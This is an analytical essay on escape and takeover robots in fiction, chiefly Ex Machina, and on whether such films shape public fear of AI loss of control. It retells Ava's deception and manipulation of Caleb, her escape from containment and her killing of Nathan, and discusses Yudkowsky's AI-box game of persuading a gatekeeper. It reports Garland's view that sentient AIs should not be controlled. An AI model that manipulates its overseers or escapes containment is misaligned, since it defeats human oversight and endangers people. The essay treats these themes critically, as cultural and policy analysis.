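# Escaped humanoid robots in fiction and public fear of losing control of AI

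## The stories, the fear, and how one could cause the other

Fiction about humanlike machines that escape or turn on their makers goes back about a century, and further if artificial creatures made of flesh count. In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot with a woman's face deceives the two men around her and escapes the house where one of them kept her locked up. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence computer network tries to exterminate humanity. Over that century, the idea that people might lose control of intelligent machines spread from novels and plays into computer science and, lately, legislation.

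A common complaint is that the films cause the fear. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk down into chains of argument, records this complaint from two speakers. They argue, roughly, that a century of robot-takeover fiction has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step, and that people also credit robots with human traits and overrate their intelligence. They conclude that public fear is a product of culture, not a rational assessment of the risks.

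The last step is weak even if the earlier ones hold. A belief can come from a film and still be correct, and specialists disagree about whether this danger is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that some experts find catastrophic outcomes implausible while others think even human extinction is plausible. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026) describes a stronger objection from the media researcher Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers. She argued that blaming science fiction is an alibi that lets scientists set aside public worries about new technology without debating them, even though nobody has established how the fiction affects opinion.

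### The terms

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. Official definitions agree on this but differ on how severe and lasting the situation must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

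Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared many definitions of loss of control, found no consensus, and proposed a scale with three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

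Loss of control can be active, when an AI system undermines the people overseeing it, or passive, when people hand over so many decisions that they lose control without any machine resisting them. Robot films are mostly about the active kind, but E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, in which humanity depends on a vast machine until it fails, depicts the passive kind.

The standards body ISO (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. A chatbot is therefore not a robot, because it has no body. A humanoid robot is a robot with a humanlike body, and an android is a humanoid robot that can pass for a person. Definitions of loss of control don't mention a body, yet fictional AI often has one. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national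 academy of sciences, based on workshops with more than 150 experts, offers three reasons. People use themselves as the model for an intelligent being. They also imagine machines doing human work, so they give them a worker's shape. Finally, film needs bodies on screen, and actors are the cheapest way to provide them.

Containment means physically or digitally restricting an AI system so that it can affect the world only through channels its operators allow. In films, this usually involves locks, walls and glass. Operators can contain software by withholding, for example, an internet connection or the authority to run code or spend money. Stix and colleagues call the opportunities open to a system its affordances and the authority its operators give it its permissions. A system with many affordances and broad permissions is barely contained.

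Self-awareness is a system's sense of itself and its situation. It differs from intelligence, since a program can play superb chess with no notion that it is a program. It also differs from behaving as if aware, which is all an audience sees. AI researchers use a narrower term, situational awareness, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a system's ability to obtain and use information about itself, about how people can modify it, or about its setting, such as whether it is being tested. This definition is based on observable output and applies whether or not the system is conscious.

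A machine needs situational awareness to plot its way out of a cell. Whether it also needs an inner life is a separate question, as is whether people believe it has one. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that people's beliefs are easier to study and already matter, because whether people see a system as conscious will influence how they regulate it and live with it, even if scientists come to agree that it is not.

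In an escape story, a captive or owned machine gets free of its makers, with or without harming them, whereas in a takeover story, machines seize power over humanity. An escape ends one keeper's authority over one machine and may leave everyone else unaffected, at least within the story. On the scale of Stix and colleagues, an android's departure from a private house, even if permanent, would be hard to rank above a deviation, while a machine victory in *The Terminator* would be strict loss of control.

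Neither plot covers the whole worry. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains it, and they can lose it to systems far below superhuman intelligence. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects to the films' pacing. Its *Q&A* (2026) warns that loss of control would probably not arrive overnight with blinking red lights, and borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt gradually and then suddenly.

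### From Frankenstein to Ex Machina

The usual starting point is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), though its creature is biological and nobody holds it captive; its maker runs away from it. Later writers took from Shelley the pattern of a made being that turns on its maker. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816), the hero falls in love with a young woman, discovers that she is an automaton and goes mad. The story has no uprising, but it is an early example of a machine that deceives by looking human.

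Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its robots are manufactured workers who rebel, destroy their human owners and take over.

Isaac Asimov called the fear of mechanical men the "Frankenstein complex" and thought it misplaced. His first robot story, "Robbie" (1940), is about a harmless robot nursemaid and a mother who distrusts it. A 1942 story set out his Three Laws of Robotics, built-in rules that forbid a robot to harm people. The suspicion that a stock plot was feeding a groundless fear therefore dates back at least to the 1940s, when the first computers were built.

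Films alternate between the two plots. In Michael Crichton's *Westworld* (1973), androids in an amusement park begin to kill the guests. They have no plan; something like an infection spreads through the machines, and the technicians cannot stop it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes a similar point, that an AI does not have to seek power for people to lose control of it, because being unpredictable is enough. Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982) is an escape story told largely from the hunter's side. Its "replicants", artificial people whose owners use them as slaves off Earth, come back to demand a longer life from their manufacturer, and by the end much of the audience's sympathy is with them. *The Terminator* followed two years later with the best-known takeover, and *Ex Machina* returned to the story of a single captive.

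The fiction and the expert worry are also linked. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, wrote about machines taking control in a piece published after his death. As *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes, he cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) there, although the machines in the novel never take control.

### Four claims inside one

"Such stories shape public fear of AI" can mean at least four things:

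- Stories supply the picture people have of AI.
- Stories supply the words and examples people argue with.
- Stories raise the level of fear.
- Stories change what people want done about AI.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A person may picture AI as a chrome skeleton with red eyes and find the image funny. Another may use "Skynet", the computer network in the *Terminator* films, as shorthand for a worry that began with a layoff. Someone else may leave the cinema frightened but not want the government to act, because the film made the outcome look inevitable.

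The claim about pictures rests on the fact that most people know little about the technology. The Royal Society points out that their expectations then come from the applications they have used and the stories in circulation. Evidence for the claim about words and examples has to come from listening to people talk. Pintér's review includes British focus groups whose members often brought up science fiction, but as metaphor and frequently with irony. Pintér concludes from the English-language research up to 2025 that science fiction is a cultural frame of reference for AI and robots, and that its effects on the public are not linear and depend heavily on context. That conclusion supports the claims about pictures and words better than the claim about fear.

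Stories could also influence the law without frightening the public. The Royal Society says policymakers may respond to a narrative because it resonates with voters or because they have absorbed it themselves. It warns that false fears can lead to regulation that stifles useful technology, or to effort spent regulating things that don't need it. But in its case study of nuclear power, some workshop participants thought public dread had been partly helpful because it pushed the industry to build safety into its culture. These are judgments rather than measurements, but they are enough to show that finding the public afraid is different from finding that it wants the wrong thing.

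### How a film could change a mind

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and each predicts something different.

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to repeated media portrayals changes what people believe about the real world. George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed it in the 1970s for television as a whole, and later researchers applied it to single genres. On this theory, someone who has watched *Westworld*, *The Terminator* and thirty films like them comes to expect that a clever machine will eventually turn on its owner. If cultivation is at work, this belief should strengthen with years of viewing, depend little on any single film, and match whatever the genre shows most often. Long exposure to friendly robots should therefore build trust instead of fear.

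Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, and the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued in 2000 that it lowers resistance to what the story implies. A viewer of *Ex Machina* who is hoping that the robot gets out is unlikely to ask why a machine would want to leave. The predicted effect depends on how absorbed viewers are rather than how much they watch, so among people who watch the same film, the absorbed ones should change their minds more than the bored ones and think of fewer objections. Their fear could rise or fall. An absorbed viewer may side with the captive, and could come out of *Blade Runner* less afraid of replicants and angrier at the company that sells them.

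Framing means presenting an issue through one storyline, such as progress or danger, which influences how people judge it. An editor who illustrates an article about hospital software with a still from *The Terminator* frames the software as a threat. Researchers can test framing fairly easily by giving randomly chosen groups the same facts under different storylines and comparing their judgments. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports a similar test. Participants answered questions about AI, including whether humans risk losing control of it, before and after reading realistic passages, and any immediate effects of humanlike wording were modest. A passage of text is a much smaller exposure than a feature film, so cinema could still have a larger effect.

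Priming means reminding people of something just before asking them a question, to see whether it changes their answers. For example, an interviewer might mention *The Terminator* and then ask about military robots. If priming works, people who got the reminder should answer differently from people who did not, and the difference should soon fade. Priming is therefore unlikely to explain a lasting fear, though it could easily distort a poll. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested it in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. According to Pintér, priming made no significant difference by itself, but the link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons was especially strong when people had thought about science fiction beforehand. This may be because a reminder has little effect on people who have watched little science fiction.

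People judge an event more likely when an example is easy to recall, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone asked whether an AI could break out of confinement might remember the robot in *Ex Machina* walking out of the house and answer "probably". If stories work this way, people should overrate dangers that have a famous film and underrate equally serious ones that don't. The Royal Society is similarly concerned that humanoid robots may overshadow weak digital infrastructure and biased automated decisions, which are hard to turn into compelling stories. Pintér's review covers tests of framing and priming but none of ease of recall, so the mechanism is intuitive but has little direct evidence behind it.

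### Why the effect is hard to measure

The simplest study, which would ask people how much science fiction they watch and how afraid of AI they are, could not show whether the films cause the fear, because people choose what they watch. Someone who already finds machines sinister may seek out *The Terminator* or avoid it, and someone who loves technology may watch many robot films. A correlation between viewing and fear could therefore reflect the films' effect on viewers, the viewers' taste in films, or a third trait that influences both.

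The same problem arises for a whole culture, because film-makers choose their subjects too. The Royal Society describes an analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring motif in films about AI. Control also came up in the Society's public dialogue on machine learning. Films may have given people this worry, or writers may have picked up a worry that people already had. Pintér leans towards older roots for both the stories and the fear, and traces the plots back to myths such as Prometheus and Pandora.

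A second obstacle to comparing viewers with non-viewers is that hardly anyone is a true non-viewer. According to the Royal Society, many print and online news outlets in Britain prefer to illustrate discussions of AI safety with the Terminator, so newspaper readers who have never watched the film still see its robot. This biases the comparison towards finding no effect, because the trope may have influenced both groups.

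*AI as We Describe It* (2025) cites studies and opinion polls suggesting that public attitudes to a new technology can "mirror the news media's stance". But real AI news appears at the same time as the films, and sometimes one article covers both. In May 2014, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists asked in *The Independent* whether people were taking AI seriously enough, and the headline tied their warning to *Transcendence*, a film about AI then in cinemas. *Ex Machina* premiered that December. A pollster who found more worry in 2015 than in 2013 could not have told whether the films or the warnings had caused it.

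No single method solves all of these problems. Randomly assigning people to watch a film keeps them from choosing it themselves, but the session lasts only an hour or two, and everyone in the comparison group has grown up with the Terminator. A survey can cover a lifetime of viewing but cannot show whether the films or the fear came first. Following the same people for years and recording both the films they watch and the news they read would work better, but Pintér found no long-term studies and few experiments of any kind.

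## How Ex Machina presents self-awareness, captivity and escape

*Ex Machina* may not make its viewers afraid of AI. It shows them one machine, kept in a house by an owner who intends to erase its memory, and they could come away fearing the owner rather than the machine.

Alex Garland, a British novelist and screenwriter, wrote *Ex Machina* and made his directing debut with it. In *The Inner Lives of Robots*, an April 2015 interview in Scientific American, he said the film grew out of an argument with a friend who shared the physicist Roger Penrose's view that something people do not yet understand about consciousness rules out a sentient machine. Garland instinctively disliked this idea and started reading about AI to keep up with his friend. He got the idea for the film while reading books such as *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, in which Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics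 at Imperial College London, treats consciousness as a physical phenomenon.

Shanahan became known as the film's scientific adviser, but in Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), a podcast interview, he says he "grabbed" the title and may never have held it officially. The script was about 95% finished when he first read it, and he corrected only a few phrases. The geneticist Adam Rutherford also checked the science. The film's ideas about machine minds are therefore mostly Garland's own, drawn from his reading, rather than AI researchers' predictions.

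### The plot

Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)* gives the dialogue of the finished film. Garland's screenplay, available on the AI platform Hugging Face, includes stage directions and differs from the film in a few places.

Caleb Smith, a 26-year-old programmer at the search company Blue Book, wins a staff lottery to spend a week with its founder, Nathan Bateman. A helicopter flies him over Nathan's land for two hours and leaves him some distance from the house because the pilot isn't allowed any closer. Much of the house is underground, and Nathan tells Caleb it is really a research facility. Caleb's keycard opens only some of the doors. After Caleb signs a non-disclosure agreement, Nathan says that he has built an AI and that Caleb will be the human part of a Turing test.

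The AI is Ava, a robot with a woman's face and a partly transparent body. She and Caleb talk through a glass wall in a series of numbered sessions. In the second, she complains that he asks all the questions, and he tells her that he is single and that his parents died in a car crash when he was 15. Then the power fails and the cameras go off. Ava tells him not to trust Nathan, and when the power returns she is chatting about books. When Nathan asks about the power cut later that second day, Caleb lies for Ava and says nothing happened.

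In the third session, Ava puts on a dress, proposes a date and tells Caleb that his expressions show he is attracted to her. In the fourth, she admits that she causes the power cuts by reversing the current in the plates that charge her batteries. In the fifth, she tests him, catches him lying, and asks why anyone may switch her off when nobody may do that to him.

Nathan then says he will build another model after Ava. He will extract her mind and partly reformat it, keeping her body but erasing her memories. Caleb gets him drunk, takes his keycard and finds recordings of earlier female robots, one of whom repeatedly asks why he won't let her out. Kyoko, a silent servant who Nathan says knows no English, peels back her skin to reveal that she is a robot too. Caleb is so shaken that he cuts open his arm to check that he is human.

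During the next power cut, Caleb tells Ava his plan. He will get Nathan drunk again, reprogram the locks, and walk out with her that night, leaving Nathan locked inside. She only has to cut the power at ten. But that evening Nathan refuses to drink. He has heard everything through a battery-powered camera, and he tells Caleb that the whole week was a test of whether Ava could use him to escape. At ten the power fails. Caleb reveals that he suspected Nathan was listening and changed the locks the day before.

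Nathan knocks Caleb down, arms himself with a metal bar and finds Ava and Kyoko in a corridor. He orders Ava back to her room. She asks whether he will ever let her out if she goes. He says yes, and she runs at him. He breaks off her forearm. Kyoko stabs him in the back with a kitchen knife, and he disables her by hitting her in the face. Ava takes the knife and kills him.

Ava finds Caleb and asks, "Will you stay here?" While he watches, she repairs herself with an arm and skin from the earlier robots until she looks entirely human. Then she takes Nathan's keycard and leaves. The door locks Caleb inside, and she ignores his shouts. The helicopter meant for him flies her out instead, and the film ends with her standing in a crowd at a city intersection.

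### Testing the judge

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Garland at first got this wrong, and one of the people who checked his script pointed out that the judge must not know what he is talking to. Garland turned the correction into dialogue. Caleb raises the objection after his first session, and Nathan replies that Ava would pass for human if Caleb only heard her voice. He says the real test is to show Caleb a robot and see if he still feels "she has consciousness".

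Shanahan admires this line and calls the procedure the Garland test. A machine passes Turing's test by making the judge believe it is human. Caleb knows from the start that Ava is a machine, so only his attitude toward her can change. Shanahan connects this to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. On Shanahan's reading, people treat others as conscious because those others behave like fellow creatures, without working it out from evidence. Caleb likewise comes to treat Ava as a person after a few conversations, without reasoning his way to a conclusion about her. The neuroscientist Anil Seth concluded in NeuroBanter's *Ex Machina* (2015), a review he first published in *New Scientist*, that the procedure tests the human rather than the machine.

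Garland ran the same test on his audience. In NPR's *More Fear of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence in Ex Machina* (2015), he said the film presents something that is unmistakably a machine, then gradually removes the viewer's sense that it is one, while the machinery stays in plain sight. The soundtrack gives Ava a heartbeat-like pulse and a "slightly nursery" quality that suggests innocence. He and his effects team also avoided gold, bare metal and white plastic because these reminded them of the robots in *Star Wars*, *Metropolis* and *I, Robot*, according to PRI's *Ex Machina director Alex Garland says love your robot* (2018). Alicia Vikander, who plays Ava, had the idea of moving like a perfect human instead of a stiff robot. In *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina's questions* (Robinson, 2015), Garland said this perfection makes her look both right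 and slightly wrong.

Nathan, however, is testing whether Ava can use Caleb to escape. He calls her "a rat in a maze" and says Caleb was her one way out. To use him, Nathan says, she needed self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality and empathy. Nathan had picked Caleb because Caleb's search history suggested a decent young man with no family and no girlfriend. When Caleb asks whether Nathan based Ava's face on the pornography Caleb had looked at, Nathan doesn't deny it. In *Old Answers to New Questions*, a review for psychologists, Roess (2016) explains that Nathan considers a being intelligent if it forms and pursues goals, and that answering questions well doesn't prove it does.

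Nathan tells Caleb that Ava "demonstrated true AI", but some retellings claim more. The plot summary that accompanies the Scraps from the Loft transcript, for example, describes a demonstration of "true consciousness".

To escape, Ava has to understand that she is a captive and that Nathan may erase her. She also has to work out what Caleb wants, believes and fears, and choose words that will make him act. Her success therefore shows situational awareness, in the researchers' sense, and great skill at persuasion. It doesn't show whether she feels anything, because a machine that felt nothing could escape in the same way as one that suffered terribly. Caleb recognizes this difficulty on his second day, when he says that playing chess against a computer won't reveal whether it knows what chess is. Nathan suggests that Ava might be deliberately pretending to feel affection, rather than feeling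 it or simulating it automatically. Pretending would require her to understand another mind, but it still wouldn't require her to feel anything.

### Whether Ava feels anything

The design of Nathan's test also makes most of the evidence for Ava's self-awareness unreliable. She tells Caleb that being tested makes her sad and that she waited for him all night, but she needs his help to escape and may be saying these things to get it. The scenes in which she has nothing to gain from him are more useful evidence.

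On the recording that Nathan plays back at the end, he tells Ava that Caleb can see them but not hear them. She then asks Nathan, "Is it strange to have made something that hates you?" She can't be saying this for Caleb's benefit, and it's hard to see what she gains by saying it to her jailer. The remark may well be sincere, but a machine with no inner life might also say it if it had learned how prisoners talk.

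Ava also shows a possible sign of self-awareness on her way out, when she stops at the top of the stairs, looks back over the house and smiles to herself. Shanahan saw an early cut and told Garland to remove the smile because it was too human, but Garland thought it was important and kept it. Shanahan believes Garland would ask why anyone would smile in private unless they were conscious as people are. A private smile is weaker evidence of consciousness in Ava than in a person, because she learned facial expressions from the cameras of the world's mobile phones, which Nathan had secretly switched on. A system with that training might smile whether or not it felt anything.

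In the third session, Ava tells Caleb that she would like to stand at a busy intersection and watch people. She goes there when she no longer has any reason to impress him, which suggests the wish was real. Booker Horror's critical essay *Ex Machina (2014, Director Alex Garland)* offers a colder explanation, that she goes there to collect data for planning her next moves.

Garland's screenplay includes a shot that briefly shows the helicopter pilot through Ava's eyes. Facial-recognition lines flutter around his face, and when he speaks, the audience hears pulses of monotone noise instead of words. In the stage direction, Garland calls the effect "completely alien". The film-makers tried a version in a rough cut and then dropped it. Shanahan thinks that viewers lean towards seeing Ava as straightforwardly conscious, and that the shot would have made them doubt it. He adds that a creature this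 alien could still be conscious and able to suffer.

Caleb tells Ava about Mary, a scientist in a philosophical thought experiment who knows every fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she walks out and sees a blue sky, she learns what colour feels like. Caleb says that the computer is Mary in the room and the human is Mary outside. Ava has never left her own room when she hears this. She gets out by the end of the film, but a camera can't show whether she learns what seeing the world feels like, as Mary did.

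Garland told Robinson that he sees value in posing unanswerable questions, such as whether Ava has an emotional life or is faking one. He theorized that none of her motives would be unconscious, so she could always say why she was angry or afraid, whereas people often don't know.

Experts have not settled the general question of whether machines can be conscious. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won an essay prize in 2025, Seth has since argued that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He also argues that building AI that even seems conscious is a bad idea. If he is right about consciousness, an Ava running on ordinary chips would probably have been persuasive but not conscious. Nathan built her brain from a "structured gel" instead of circuits, but no one in the film says the gel is alive.

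### How the containment fails

Nathan keeps Ava behind glass in a remote, mostly underground house. Cameras cover her rooms, and Caleb can't use the telephone. If the power fails, every door locks so that nobody can open the building by cutting the electricity.

The power failures Ava causes seal the doors, but they also give her a few minutes at a time alone with Caleb. He makes her escape possible by changing one rule so that a power failure opens the doors instead. Nathan discovers the plan but fails to stop it because he assumes Caleb hasn't carried it out yet.

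The other failures are human as well. Nathan drinks until he passes out with his keycard in his pocket. He thinks of Kyoko as an appliance and lets her move around the house, where she has access to kitchen knives. The pilot who comes to collect Caleb leaves with Ava instead, although he has never met her.

The idea that a captive AI would escape by persuading its keeper predates *Ex Machina*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, presented it in a 2002 dialogue. One speaker suggests keeping an AI in sealed hardware that can communicate only with its programmers. The other answers that this might hold a machine less intelligent than people, but a far more intelligent one would persuade somebody to let it out, because "Humans are not secure". Yudkowsky then acted out the scene twice by text chat, playing the AI while a volunteer played the gatekeeper. The players kept the conversations secret,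 and he describes the results as strictly anecdotal.

There is good reason to doubt that such games prove much. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI player's success rate at about half, which it finds surprising because the gatekeeper can win just by saying no. If the skill carried over to real life, Yudkowsky should be able to talk a prison guard into releasing him within a few hours, which the essay considers very unlikely.

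Caleb is a much easier target than Yudkowsky's gatekeeper, who knows his job is to refuse, has made up his mind beforehand, and sees only text. Nobody has told Caleb that he is guarding anything. He sees a face that may have been made to please him, and he has just learned that Nathan intends to destroy the person he thinks he is talking to. Yudkowsky notes that under lax security a real AI could get out by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone, but his rules exclude that case unless the players agree to it beforehand, because the game is meant to test something else. Caleb is closer to the janitor. The film thus dramatises a weaker but more believable claim than the thought experiment's, which is that a containment system is only as good as the least committed person with access to it. Nathan knew this and chose Caleb because of it, but he wrongly believed that he would catch the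 escape in time.

### Rival readings of the escape

Many people have taken the story as a warning. The AI commentator Azeem connected it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people will find it very hard to control a strategising AI or to know what it would do once free. The plot fits this argument, since two intelligent men study Ava closely and each thinks he understands her, but one ends up dead and the other locked in. Nathan predicts that AIs will look back on humans the way humans look at fossil skeletons, and Caleb replies with the line Robert Oppenheimer quoted about the atomic bomb. Booker Horror's essay describes Ava's arrival in the city as something of an invasion.

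Garland rejected this reading when the Scientific American interviewer put it to him. He thinks the lesson is that people "shouldn't be trying to control" sentient AIs, because such beings would have rights, rather than that people would be unable to control them. He told the NZ Herald that he meant to tell a story "effectively on the side of the machine", not a cautionary tale. He still called AI potentially dangerous and compared it to nuclear power, which he rather likes.

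In Garland's account, then, Ava is a prisoner who breaks out of jail, and at least some viewers saw her that way. Ratcliffe (2015), in *Artificial intelligence with a consciousness*, wrote that her suffering evokes a sense of injustice and asked whether a conscious being should be entitled to freedom. If Ava is a prisoner, killing Nathan is easy to defend. He had kept her and her predecessors locked up, was going to wipe her memory, and had just smashed her arm with a metal bar. Ava even gives him a last chance. She can detect lies, and she attacks only after he promises to let her out. The screenplay specifies a close-up of his face at that moment.

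Caleb risks his life for Ava, but she leaves him in a sealed building in the wilderness, where he will presumably die. Roess considers this a flaw in the story. He cites research on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. When simulated players meet repeatedly, those who return favours and sometimes forgive generally beat those who always exploit others. He argues that an AI as capable as Ava would know better than to abandon her only ally.

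But the result Roess relies on is about players who will meet again, and Ava has no plans to see Caleb again. He is also the only person outside Nathan's circle of robots who knows what she is. In Roess's favour, Ava could have used some help. In the screenplay, her battery lasts 26 hours, and Caleb plans to find her a charging plate on the way. Garland left that exchange out of the finished film. A defender of Ava might add that Caleb first had the idea of leaving a man locked in the house, because he meant to do it to Nathan.

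Garland's case for Ava's rights depends on her being sentient, and he leaves open whether she is. If she is, her escape is a jailbreak, and Nathan is a jailer who has killed a series of other minds. If she isn't, her escape is a security failure in which an engineer's dangerous product got loose because of Caleb's compassion. Viewers can accept either interpretation, and the two should have opposite effects on how much they fear AI.

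Some critics think the film is barely about AI. A computing academic, reviewing it for The Conversation, called the AI "incidental" and compared the story to *The Stepford Wives*, in which the men of a town replace their wives with obedient automata. In this reading, the film is about a male fantasy of a perfect, subservient sex robot, and its horror is a woman who fights back. Helen Lewis, who interviewed Garland for the New Statesman, also saw a male fantasy in the film but thought Garland was critiquing it. Nathan sees himself as a creator-god and Caleb as a knight rescuing a lady, and neither man considers that Ava might have thoughts of her own. The same disregard is more brutal in Nathan's treatment of Kyoko, whom he uses for housework and sex.

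Lewis also thought Garland had repeated the problem he was describing, because the camera lingers on naked women while the men keep their trousers on. Garland answered that adding naked men would have blurred the inequality he wanted to expose. Both may be right, since the nudity can serve an argument and still give some viewers what Nathan wanted from it. Either way, the film links danger to a beautiful woman's deceit, an old theme that has little to do with computers.

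Garland talked at least as much about technology companies. Nathan's fortune comes from a search engine, he trained Ava by tapping the world's phones, and he used an employee's private searches to manipulate him. Garland told Scientific American that he suspected the wave of AI films at the time was really about surveillance. While the film was being financed, someone accepted the walking, talking robot but doubted that audiences would believe a phone could gather so much data. Then Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed how much data governments were collecting. Garland told NPR that public anxiety about AI was largely misplaced and closer to "tech paranoia", and he told Time that people feel tech companies are opaque while they themselves are not. If he is right, a viewer who leaves *Ex Machina* uneasy may be worried about companies like Google, and a survey question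 about "fear of AI" would group that viewer with someone who fears an uprising.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ex Machina* gives a mythical interpretation, calling Ava a "successor entity" and comparing her story to Genesis: her name is close to Eve, Nathan behaves like Jehovah, and she becomes aware of her nakedness, clothes herself and walks out through the garden. Nathan's keycard, which opens only some rooms, comes from the tale of Bluebeard, who forbade his wife to enter the room where he kept the bodies of her predecessors. Garland also sees AIs as successors, but he is hopeful about them and said the horror in the film "is with people". He told Robinson that AIs would be a continuation of humanity, like children, whom parents want to outlive them, and that they might survive when the rest of us die on this planet.

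Little in the film shows machines beginning to replace humanity. Ava makes no copies of herself, contacts no other machines outside the house and shows no interest in power. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction considers it old-fashioned that she is a single, separate being, given that her maker's business is a worldwide network. Viewers who think her escape is the beginning of the end for humanity have to imagine what happens next, perhaps drawing on other films.

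### Reception and reach

*Ex Machina* opened in Britain in January 2015 and in the United States that April. It cost about $15 million (£11 million), a budget Garland kept low so that he could make a film of conversations without adding action scenes. Universal declined to release it in America, so the smaller distributor A24 did. It earned about $38 million worldwide. It won the Academy Award for visual effects, and Garland was nominated for his screenplay. Rotten Tomatoes rated 92% of 289 critics' reviews as positive. Several critics disliked the violent ending; Ignatiy Vishnevetsky of *The A.V. Club* complained that a film of ideas had turned into a corny slasher.

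Scientists disagreed about the merits of *Ex Machina*. Seth wrote that the film made him feel lucky to be a neuroscientist. Shanahan told the New Statesman that getting the Turing test into *Empire*, a popular film magazine, deserved a prize in itself. The reviewer for The Conversation thought Garland had sacrificed intelligent argument for drama and relied on clichés about superintelligence, at a time when famous technologists were already giving such fears too much credit. *The Skeptic Presence of Mind*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, found the film's treatment of consciousness unsatisfying.

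Academics nevertheless used the film to discuss AI with the public. Shanahan told Smith, in *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*, that screenings and panel discussions had given him a great chance to do so. Asked what film he would make himself, he suggested one in which people and AIs live together in harmony. Years later, The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2019) reported on a similar event, where a panellist used Ava to explain different kinds of intelligence. Unlike most people who watch a thriller, the audience there heard an expert discuss the film straight afterwards.

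The film's box office limits how much it could have directly changed public opinion. At ten dollars a ticket, $38 million comes to fewer than four million cinema visits worldwide. More people have since watched it at home, and many others know Ava only as a picture. By 2017 Shanahan was calling her image iconic and saying that "you see it everywhere". The picture shows a robot with a woman's face and a transparent body, but not Nathan, the locked room or her reasons for leaving it.

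## How films as a whole portray robots and AI

Ava looks like a fairly ordinary film robot. It is harder to say whether she behaves like one, because researchers have classified fictional machines in different ways, including by their bodies, their jobs and the plots they appear in. The researchers mostly agree that screen robots look human, but they differ on how often the machines turn against people, largely because each study chose its films differently.

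### Bodies and jobs

Roboticists at Sharif University of Technology in Iran made one of the more detailed counts. In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) went through 134 films and tagged 108 distinct robots by appearance, intelligence, job and conduct. They required a score above 5 out of 10 on the film database IMDb, then chose mainly by current popularity because they wanted to know what people expect of future robots. About a third of the films came from the latest five years and fewer than 6% from before 1980. The list also includes television series such as *Black Mirror*. *Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), a paper about exaggerated claims for AI, incorrectly describes the list as the 134 most highly rated science fiction films on IMDb.

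Of the 108 robots, 74 were humanoid. Of those 74, 63 showed metal at some point, even if skin normally covered it, and 68 could interact with people at an almost human level. Ava has all three traits. Three-quarters of the most humanlike robots also had short human names like hers, and the list includes another Ava, from the 2013 film *The Machine*. When the study appeared, real robots could not yet converse fluently. Chatbots, which have no bodies, have since learned to converse.

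Most robots in this sample were obedient. Of the 59 that worked as servants or assistants, 49 were loyal to their owners. The category closest to an escape story is the "Freedman", a service robot that leaves its job during the plot. Freedmen make up 15% of the sample. Examples include Sonny in *I, Robot* and Andrew in *Bicentennial Man*, who wants people to recognise him as human and harms nobody.

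The 15% figure is probably too low. Saffari and colleagues list Samantha, the operating system in *Her*, as a servant, although she leaves her owner at the end. They put the androids of the *Westworld* series under care and entertainment, but elsewhere cite the series as a recent example of robots fighting for freedom. The list also includes characters who are only loosely robots, such as Iron Man and Doctor Octopus, a man with mechanical arms. The *Terminator* series has six entries, one for each film, because every sequel introduced a new machine.

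Altmeyer and colleagues draw from this survey a common plot in which people look down on self-aware machines that want to survive, and the resulting conflict threatens humanity. The survey describes such stories and calls human cruelty to robots a common theme, but gives no count of such stories. Its finding of 49 loyal servants out of 59 is also unexpected for a genre that is supposed to be about revolt.

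### Machines without bodies

Written fiction can more easily include machines that don't look human. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) analysed 115 fictional AI systems. Six critics and a writer from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan helped set the selection criteria. The selection had to cover different periods and media, include works with a large social impact, and favour the original when several machines were alike. Of the machines selected, 93 came from novels and only seven from films, while 55 came from Japan and 52 from the United States.

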